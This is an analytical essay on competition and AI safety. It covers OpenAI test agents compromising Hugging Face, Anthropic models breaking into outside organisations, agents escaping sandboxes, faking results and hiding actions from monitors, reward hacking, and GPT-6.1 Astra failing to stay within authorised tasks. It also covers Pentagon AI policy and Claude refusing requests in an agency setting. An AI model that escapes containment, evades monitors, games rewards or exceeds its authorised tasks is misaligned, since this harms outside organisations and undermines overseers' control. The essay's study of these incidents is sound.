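OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve the monitors. The company also found that, in some tests, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product. Both results come from OpenAI itself, but they suggest that the company already had most of the means to prevent the attack.

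Other facts are consistent with a simple mistake, which staff at a company without competitors could also have made. The agents used flaws in Artifactory that its makers did not know about, and OpenAI knows of no earlier attack like this by a group of AI agents. The engineer who let the run continue on 27 June may have thought it harmless.

California takes a harsher view in the lawsuit it filed in November 2026, where the state calls the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has tested this allegation, but it is the most direct charge of haste that any public authority has made against a frontier developer.

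Anthropic had similar trouble. At the end of July, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package published by one of the models had run on 15 systems. According to Fortune (2026), both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A model trained this way can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward.

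That explains why the models misbehaved, but not how a test came to be connected to real systems. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Because the incidents involve more than one developer, a single careless team cannot be the whole explanation. A shared pressure to hurry could explain them, but so could a shared training method whose dangers the whole industry underestimated, and the evidence fits both equally well.

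### Three dismissals

In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on monitoring its models. Balesni wrote that he thought the company had fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, OpenAI replied that it had found "a significant breach of trust" and that it never dismisses people for raising concerns. Korbak's case matters most for the independence of testing, because he had coordinated with METR on the Hugging Face investigation and says his managers gave the way he communicated with METR as the only reason for firing him. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

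Outsiders can't tell who is right. *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, published by Understanding AI, notes that remaining staff can't either, and may hesitate to raise their own concerns. Even a justified dismissal could therefore weaken the company's internal checks.

The researchers had also objected to a technical change. OpenAI had altered its models so that they could do more computation between one written word of reasoning and the next. This seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave less written reasoning for a monitor to check. If so, OpenAI gained performance by weakening the safety measure it was relying on after July. That would be a clearer example of trading safety for speed than anything in the attack itself, and it would not show up in counts of testing days or safety staff.

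### Promises with an exit

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger safeguards as a model's dangerous capabilities reach the levels it calls High and Critical. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It may do so only if it confirms the facts, judges that the change will not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

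OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards prevent less harm once an unprotected alternative exists. This makes sense for misuse, because a criminal choosing between two models equally useful for making a weapon will use the one that doesn't refuse. It makes much less sense for models that cause harm on their own. For example, a rival's reckless release would not have made OpenAI's agents any less dangerous to Hugging Face.

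The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a rival at 40. OpenAI could drop to 41 but not to 39. If the rival had adopted the same clause, it could not use OpenAI's cut as a reason to go below 40, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. If every company followed the clause, they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to one another. But a company that ignored it could still give the others a reason to lower theirs, and each company judges for itself whose safeguards are better.

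Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the company's earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It said it would instead publish safety plans and regular reports on risk.

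This reasoning closely resembles the race models, especially Gan's, in which one lab's restraint achieves far less than a joint slowdown. But a developer that pauses only when it is far ahead will not pause in a close race, which is when the danger is greatest in most of the models. Both documents are strong evidence for one part of the first claim, because in them the companies say that competition can weaken their own safety requirements. They do not show that either company has yet released a model it would otherwise have held back.

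The frameworks also had a gap unrelated to competition. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for models with High capabilities mainly before release, and required them during development only for models with Critical capabilities. The models behind the July attack were experimental, and OpenAI had not classed them as Critical. The company began rewriting the framework after the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it, ideally with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence like those nuclear operators prepare. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. Companies can also change their own rules, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes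 a procedure for doing so.

### Pauses and a shelved release

If competition always beat safety, no leading company would stop on its own. Several did in 2026.

OpenAI stopped the most work. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused all work in which its frontier models could run code or use internet tools inside its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. By 25 July, it had ended all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. It then suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It moved staff to security and alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. It also required monitoring of all tests and reinforcement learning in which models at or above a set capability level use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a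 severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI calls the cost and the delay to its research substantial but gives no figures.

A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It was reassured that no agent had found an easy way to reach the internet while hiding its activity from the monitors.

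The defences from the summer were evidently incomplete. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from an earlier trial review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

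On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted hacking tests with outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, while arguing that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

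Most of these decisions came after something had gone wrong, as did Uber's return to two operators per car. OpenAI's summer pause followed an attack on another company, its September pause followed an escape, and Anthropic's pause followed its own break-ins. An incident also changes a company's incentives. Before July, the danger from OpenAI's test agents fell mostly on outsiders. Afterwards, OpenAI risked lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers, so a company that cared only about profit might have paused too.

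OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain that way. The company acted on a test result, before the model had reached the public or harmed a customer, and gave up a launch while its rivals were releasing models. However, the preceding scandals had made any further failure much more damaging, and the account comes from a newspaper's sources. OpenAI also acted early with Astra, the earlier model. In August it tightened its monitoring on preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in hacking. Yet it began to release Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses.

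The pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, were long enough to repair sandboxes but too short for the slow growth of safety knowledge that makes delay valuable in Gan's scenario. OpenAI now promises to slow or stop whenever it can't make a system acceptably safe, and cites the summer pause as proof. The pause shows that the company will accept a short delay for safety after a public failure, but nobody has yet seen what it would do if the repair took a year.

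### The turn to common rules

By September, many employees of AI developers wanted all the companies to be slowed down at once. Staff at several developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to pace AI development. Wang, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, put the number of signatures at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all staff at frontier developers. Because the signers chose to take part, their views do not show what other employees believe.

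On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first, the only one a company can do alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted to press ahead.

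The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but no court can enforce the controls and audits they agreed to. The accord sets no limit on speed, so Meta and Nvidia could sign it without changing their views on that issue. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, makes audits a legal requirement. That removes the advantage of refusing one, so the law is a common rule in a way that the accord is not. But it covers only inspection, so a company can pass every audit and still move faster than safety research.

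### How the evaluators' access turned out

Anthropic was the first to carry out its promise. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that a team from METR had begun to receive the kind of access an employee has and would publish its results. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. It has also engaged the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

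OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November, so the dismissed researchers' fear that it would abandon outside audits altogether has not come true. The terms vary a great deal:

| Evaluator | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks from inside the offices, using internal tools | Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Assesses alignment and monitoring on the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
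| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Spends four months testing whether models could work covertly against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to, and can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

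The detail on Anthropic's team comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The information about the limits at OpenAI comes mostly from Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz (2026), who has no such lawsuit, reached a similar verdict in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the work valuable, but finds that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

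OpenAI has reasons for some of these limits, since an outsider with free access could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers. Anthropic keeps a right to redact for the same reason. Letting OpenAI choose whom Apollo may question is harder to defend, because Apollo might then never hear from an engineer who advised against a launch. Each developer also still picks its own evaluators, which gives the evaluators some of the New York garages' incentive to be lenient. Wijk and colleagues took no payment for the July investigation, which removes part of that incentive, but they still depended on OpenAI for access.

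Even so, this is more outside scrutiny than either company allowed a year earlier, and competition seems to have helped produce it. Altman made his pledge in direct response to Amodei's. When a safety promise wins public approval, a rival may have to match it, just as carmakers had to match one another's crash ratings. OpenAI fell short on the terms of its promise, which were harder for the public to see than the promise itself.

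### The problem of cause

Every frontier developer has competitors, so there is none without them to use as a comparison. Comparing a company with its own past doesn't isolate the effect of competition either, because other things changed too. Between 2023 and 2026, rivals multiplied, releases came faster and models became far better at hacking. A sandbox that would have contained GPT-4 failed against the agents of July 2026, and it might have failed even at a company with no rivals.

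Self-reporting makes this worse. OpenAI itself reported the timeline of the attack, the cost of monitoring, the hundredfold effect of the ChatGPT safeguards and the length of the pauses. Its admission that staff saw the message board on 27 June and let the test continue is more credible than its description of the pauses as costly, because a company gains nothing from such an admission but benefits considerably from such a description.

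A better test would look for changes within one company over a short period. If every developer published the three dates for each model, researchers could check whether a company spends less time on testing when a rival is about to launch, as Hill and Stein compared each scientist's more competitive projects with the same scientist's less competitive ones. Because the models would have similar capabilities and the managers would be the same, a consistent drop in testing time would be hard to explain by anything other than the rival's launch.

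Individual failures need a different kind of inquiry. METR wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Such an investigation could establish why an agent cheated, but not whether a manager restarted a test on 7 July to meet a deadline, because that evidence would be in schedules, messages and staff members' memories. Congress could demand such material from Boeing, and its investigators learned about the countdown clocks. California's lawsuit may allow a court to demand it from OpenAI.

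## How armed forces have tested and fielded AI

The US military has put its reasons for moving fast on AI in writing, whereas outsiders usually have to guess why a company shortened its tests. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, sent its leaders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He called military AI a race and told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

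Hegseth did not explain what he meant by alignment, give evidence for the comparison, or say at what point an imperfect system would be too dangerous to use.

### What the strategy orders

Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" he wants to eliminate, along with data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. He ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which he said "we are blowing up these barriers".

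The board can't waive laws, such as Congress's requirement that a major weapon programme complete operational testing before it enters full production. But a subscription to a language model is not a major weapon programme, so the Pentagon itself probably wrote most of the rules for testing language models, and the board can waive those.

The strategy also sets a target for the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the Pentagon's work on AI: it must arrange with developers to put their latest models into use within 30 days of public release. According to the defence magazine War on the Rocks, certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. To meet the target, both this certification and any testing of how the model behaves would have to fit into the 30 days.

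Managers have strong reasons to comply. The office ranks AI projects by speed and impact, reports monthly on how fast the leading projects deploy, and decides which systems get more money based on figures for usage and mission impact. Commanders whose exercises leave out AI may have their budgets reviewed. Hegseth asks for no figures on errors, accidents or civilian harm, so a manager who delays a system to fix a fault looks slow and gets no visible credit.

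War on the Rocks criticises the Pentagon's neglect of testing but accepts that many of the old barriers needed to go. Hegseth also wants units to try systems in the field and report back within days, which is a kind of testing. The Pentagon, however, missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. The strategy is strong evidence that a government will openly put speed ahead of safety and cite a race as the reason, but weaker evidence of how much faster its forces have fielded AI.

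### Who is left to test

The Pentagon's most independent testers work for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office's staff roughly in half and allowed seven days for the change. War on the Rocks reports that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

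A second group, the Responsible AI Division, sits inside the Chief Digital and AI Office. The division is supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also streamlining the rules, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In August 2025, the Pentagon moved the whole office to the under secretary for research and engineering. That official is also in charge of the Barrier Removal Board, and so now oversees the people whose checks the board may waive.

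The division also has few staff. A 2023 memo authorised ten positions, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled as of February 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to hire anyone while the office was being restructured. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished in April 2026.

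Competition can't explain all of this neglect. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the armed forces stopped meeting in late 2024, more than a year before Hegseth's strategy, and did not meet again until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the Pentagon ran into problems that they thought the council could have helped with.

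Directive 3000.09 is the main rule for weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The 2023 version requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for certain weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive that review if there is an urgent military need. Hegseth's strategy does not mention the directive, but it orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new priorities. The directive is a policy rather than a statute, so it is easier to change than the testing laws. It also covers only weapons, so it largely excludes software that recommends targets to people.

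### Ten projects out of 378

GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. Their answers, as reported in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), were mixed:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
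| Match with the responsible-AI tenets | Four said that none of the project's requirements matched them |
| Monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it to be continuous, three did not know |
| A body to oversee AI | Nine had set one up in their guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

The tenets are six nonbinding principles from a 2021 memo, covering subjects such as oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that people building AI at the Pentagon understood that the tenets were important, but that a memo is not an instruction.

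The six projects that had found risks may be in better shape than the four that had not, since a safety process is meant to find them. The three officials who didn't know about monitoring are more worrying, though Czyz noted that some projects were at an early stage. Some obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps could not use responsible-AI tools on classified systems, and the Air Force said suppliers of proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data and algorithms.

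GAO's sample of ten is tiny compared with the 378 AI projects the Pentagon had reported by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. GAO warns that its results do not generalise. Even if it had picked the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it can't show the effects of the January 2026 strategy, but it does show that oversight was already patchy before Hegseth told the department to move faster.

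### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon's best-known AI project is Maven, which began in 2017 as software for finding objects in images and video. The current version, made by the data company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven uses Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

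US forces used this system in Operation Epic Fury, the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Published accounts agree on the scale of the attack but differ on how many of the targets AI generated. War on the Rocks writes that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Military Times, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the software generated hundreds of coordinates, which helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets that day. If the lower figure is right, people or other systems must have supplied many of the targets. Over 38 days the campaign reached 13,000 strikes, an average of about 340 a day.

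In 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the latest public test of Maven's accuracy, the software identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. A misidentified object does not automatically become a target, because people are supposed to review it. The software may have improved a great deal since then, but War on the Rocks notes that the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether the gap has closed.

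On the first day of the war, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from more than 150 to at least 168, and most of the dead were children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been inside the base's perimeter but was walled off some time between 2013 and 2016.

Bloomberg described the Pentagon's internal investigation from officials' accounts before any public release. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an intelligence analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that the order for an overwhelming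 first assault left less time to finalise targets, and that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Some personnel had also relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the strike. The officers seem to have relied on the software to catch old data, while its makers expected the officers to catch it. Similarly, in Emery and colleagues' race model, each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

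No public account establishes that an AI system chose the school as a target, or that Claude played any part in the strike. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, because people had maintained the faulty data. Such mistakes also happen without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after CIA staff with outdated maps mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, but that finding doesn't settle whether AI contributed. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had verified the target. Lawmakers were still demanding the investigation's findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

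If the officials' account is accurate, a human check became weaker because people trusted a fast system and had little time, as Sotala and Yampolskiy had feared. That would support part of the first claim. But the deadline came from a war plan, not from a rival's AI programme. Testing Claude or the image software alone might not have found the problem, since it lay between two databases and the people who used them. After the attack, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These tools address the failure that officials described, and nobody has publicly explained why they could not have been built earlier.

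### Anthropic's two limits

A developer can also make its model safer by limiting what customers may do with it. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth's January strategy required new AI contracts to allow any lawful use, so they could not include either prohibition.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, the government publicly declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Claude was still part of Maven when the war began on 28 February. On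 6 March, the Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude.

Anthropic challenged the decision under two different laws, in two courts. It won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, whose *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judge found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, because the law at issue there did not require bad intent. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

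The Pentagon also had a safety argument. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. A safety measure that activates at the wrong moment can endanger the people who depend on the system. There is also a democratic argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Neither argument required excluding Anthropic from every contract, because the Pentagon could have tested Claude for such refusals and kept another model ready.

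On 1 May, the Pentagon expanded the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Having more suppliers improves reliability by making the military less dependent on any one model. But the military can also more easily replace a supplier that insists on a limit, much as New York drivers could take their cars to a more lenient garage. War on the Rocks notes that the Pentagon did not make a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate models.

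In June, Trump signed a memorandum that orders agencies to end contracts with companies that restrict how the military uses their technology. Like a common rule, the order applies to every supplier at once, but it removes a safety measure instead of requiring one. The memorandum also calls for reliable, controllable AI and standard testing methods, but it does not put an office in charge of this work or provide funding for it.

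In October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if it could be excluded for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes. The effect on other developers is still a prediction, but every other supplier has seen Anthropic lose a major customer over two limits while its rivals gained access.

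### A real race or a convenient one

Hegseth justified his strategy by pointing to a race, but he could have wanted fewer rules even without one. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race is itself a way to weaken safety standards.

Khlaaf and Myers West start from the risk thresholds that engineers developed for nuclear systems during the Cold War. A threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, and whoever builds the system has to show that it stays below that level. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced this practice with vaguer terms and their own tests, a change the two call "safety revisionism". They argue that a supposed race and speculative dangers to humanity's existence are then used to justify using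 AI in war before it meets the older standards. They want general-purpose models in defence to meet the same thresholds as any other safety-critical system.

Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment is a good example of what they describe, because he ranks two risks without estimating either. The Pentagon's long-standing safety standard for weapons and equipment, MIL-STD-882E, is much stricter. Engineers must classify each hazard by severity and probability, and an official with enough authority must then formally accept the remaining risk. If the standard were applied to Maven, someone would have to estimate how often the system will present a civilian building as a military target, and an official would have to accept that risk.

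But a threshold is only useful if engineers can estimate how often a system fails, which is hard for a model with countless possible uses. Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that a system whose risks nobody can estimate should not be used in a weapon. Their criticism of existential-risk arguments also addresses only part of that debate, since people who fear such risks, including Hendrycks and colleagues, often cite them as a reason to slow down.

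Paul Scharre argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI is too low to count as an arms race. But he accepts that armed forces can cut testing short if they merely believe they are in a race, and he considers the resulting accidents a serious danger. He and Khlaaf and Myers West agree that belief in a race can weaken safety, but they disagree about whether the belief is mostly an honest mistake or a useful excuse.

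The strategy suggests that fear of a rival was not Hegseth's only motive. He asks for the same pace in office software for three million staff as in planning attacks. If he were acting only out of fear of a rival, he should have been most willing to waive tests where an enemy's lead would mean losing battles, and more patient elsewhere. He had also made cuts to the testing office eight months earlier, which he defended partly as the removal of redundant work. He seems to be impatient with procedure in general, and the race adds urgency and a justification. These documents don't show how much testing would have survived if China had no military AI.

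### Other armed forces

The United States is unusually open. GAO publishes its audits, courts publish their opinions, and officials talk to reporters. China and Russia have no auditor comparable to GAO, so a simple count of known failures would make the United States look the most reckless because of its openness.

The most detailed case elsewhere is Israel's war in Gaza, which involved no race to develop AI. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about software that rated how likely people were to belong to armed groups. The officers said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a person before approving a strike. The army had reportedly approved wide use of the software after a check of several hundred people found it was right about 90 percent of the time.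 At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been marked wrongly. The Israeli army denies using AI to identify militants and says that analysts verify targets independently.

If the officers are right, the army did test the software, but then accepted an error rate that would be unacceptable in an airliner. Hamas had no similar software for the army to compete with. The pressure came from commanders who wanted more targets, as it did on the first day of the war with Iran. War can therefore weaken checks on AI even when the enemy has no AI.

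Ukraine and Russia are much closer to a true race, since each side adapts its drones to the other's within weeks or months. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both armies want software that can finish the attack without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar (2025) reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Ukrainian military intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can search for and select targets with an onboard computer. That account comes from Russia's enemy and includes little about how Russia tested the drone.

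Ukrainian developers have not automated everything they could. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company has repeatedly had to decide how much AI to use. An army under attack has little use for a drone that attacks the wrong thing, so competition gives it a reason to find out what works. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University says the Pentagon should consider responsible AI the same as AI that works in operations. That equivalence holds for faults that lose battles, but it is less reliable for faults that kill civilians without affecting the battle.

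The public evidence on China is mostly what its specialists write. Sam Bresnick read 64 Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that defence experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI. The articles predate the current generation of models and don't show what the army did about these problems. But they are some evidence against the claim that China's military ignores safety, which people often give as a reason for not delaying deployment.

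### When waiting costs lives

People can also die because a military delays fielding AI. A soldier may be killed because a drone lost its signal, or a city may be hit because its air defences reacted too slowly. Hegseth's claim that the risks of delay outweigh those of an imperfect system is sometimes true, and a simple hypothetical example shows when.

Suppose an army loses 10 lives a month with its present method. A new system would probably cut this to 6, but there is a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden fault and would raise the losses to 30. With the untested system, the army would lose an average of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 30 = 8.4 lives a month, so fielding it at once is better than never fielding it. Over a year, the army would lose an average of 100.8 lives, compared with 120 under the present method.

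Suppose the army could also test the system first, with a three-month test that always reveals the fault, and field it only if it is sound. The army would lose 10 lives a month during the test and, on average, 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 a month afterwards. The total for the year would be 3 × 10 + 9 × 6.4 = 87.6, about 13 fewer than if it fielded the system at once. In this example, testing first saves lives as long as the test takes less than about 6.7 months. An official who compares the new system only with the old one would overlook the option of testing first.

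So far, the example assumes that nobody notices a faulty system once it is in use. Suppose instead that the army would notice after m months and go back to its old method. Fielding at once then leads to 76.8 + 2m deaths over the year, while testing for T months first leads to 76.8 + 3.6T. Fielding at once therefore leads to fewer deaths whenever m is less than 1.8 times T. If the test takes three months, the army would have to notice the fault within 5.4 months for fielding at once to be the better choice.

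The case for speed is therefore strongest where failures are quick to see and easy to correct. A drone pilot knows within seconds that a drone has missed and can report it the same day. A wrong entry in a targeting database produces no such immediate sign. The analyst's observation about the Minab site reportedly went unused for almost seven years, and the first clear sign of the error was the strike. When software wrongly labels a man as a militant and he is killed, the military may even record his death as a success.

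If a system halves the error rate per strike but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes rises by half. Total harm could still fall if the extra strikes shorten the war or stop attacks that would have killed more people, but an accuracy test can't measure those effects.

Delay mostly endangers an army's own soldiers and the civilians they defend, while targeting errors mostly endanger civilians on the other side. This is a stark example of a hazard externality. A commander who counts only losses on his own side will judge almost any delay too dangerous, even when counting everyone's losses would favour waiting.

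An army can first field an AI system in uses where mistakes show up quickly and do little damage, and keep testing it for other uses. Hegseth's field experiments could work this way, and the Barrier Removal Board could waive a slow test for a supply-planning program while keeping one for software that selects targets. But the strategy does not call for the board to estimate what flaws a waived test would have found, or who would be hurt if those flaws were missed.

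## The argument for general over domain-specific safety measures

An army might use an AI system to plan supplies while still testing it for choosing targets. This approach establishes safety one use at a time, as most safety engineering does, and it has worked very well in aviation. Anyone arguing for general safety measures has to explain why the same approach would fail for a general-purpose model.

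### How engineers make one use safe

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adapts the usual procedure to AI. One of her examples is a program that looks for cancer in photographs of skin. With some invented details added, the steps are:

1. Engineers state what the system is for and where it may operate. This one will advise skin specialists at one hospital, using photographs that nurses take with one type of camera. Developers of self-driving cars call such a description an operational design domain. A car may be safe on a highway in clear weather but not on city streets.
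2. They list the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to harm. In Khlaaf's example, the training data do not represent all skin tones properly, so the program may miss cancers in patients who are not white.
3. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, and set safety requirements wherever the risk is too high. Khlaaf rates this hazard "critical" and "probable", the second-highest grade on both scales. The hospital might require the program to find 95 percent of cancers in every group of patients and to refer doubtful cases to a doctor.
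4. They test the system against the requirements, fix what fails and rate the hazards again, until the remaining risk is tolerable.
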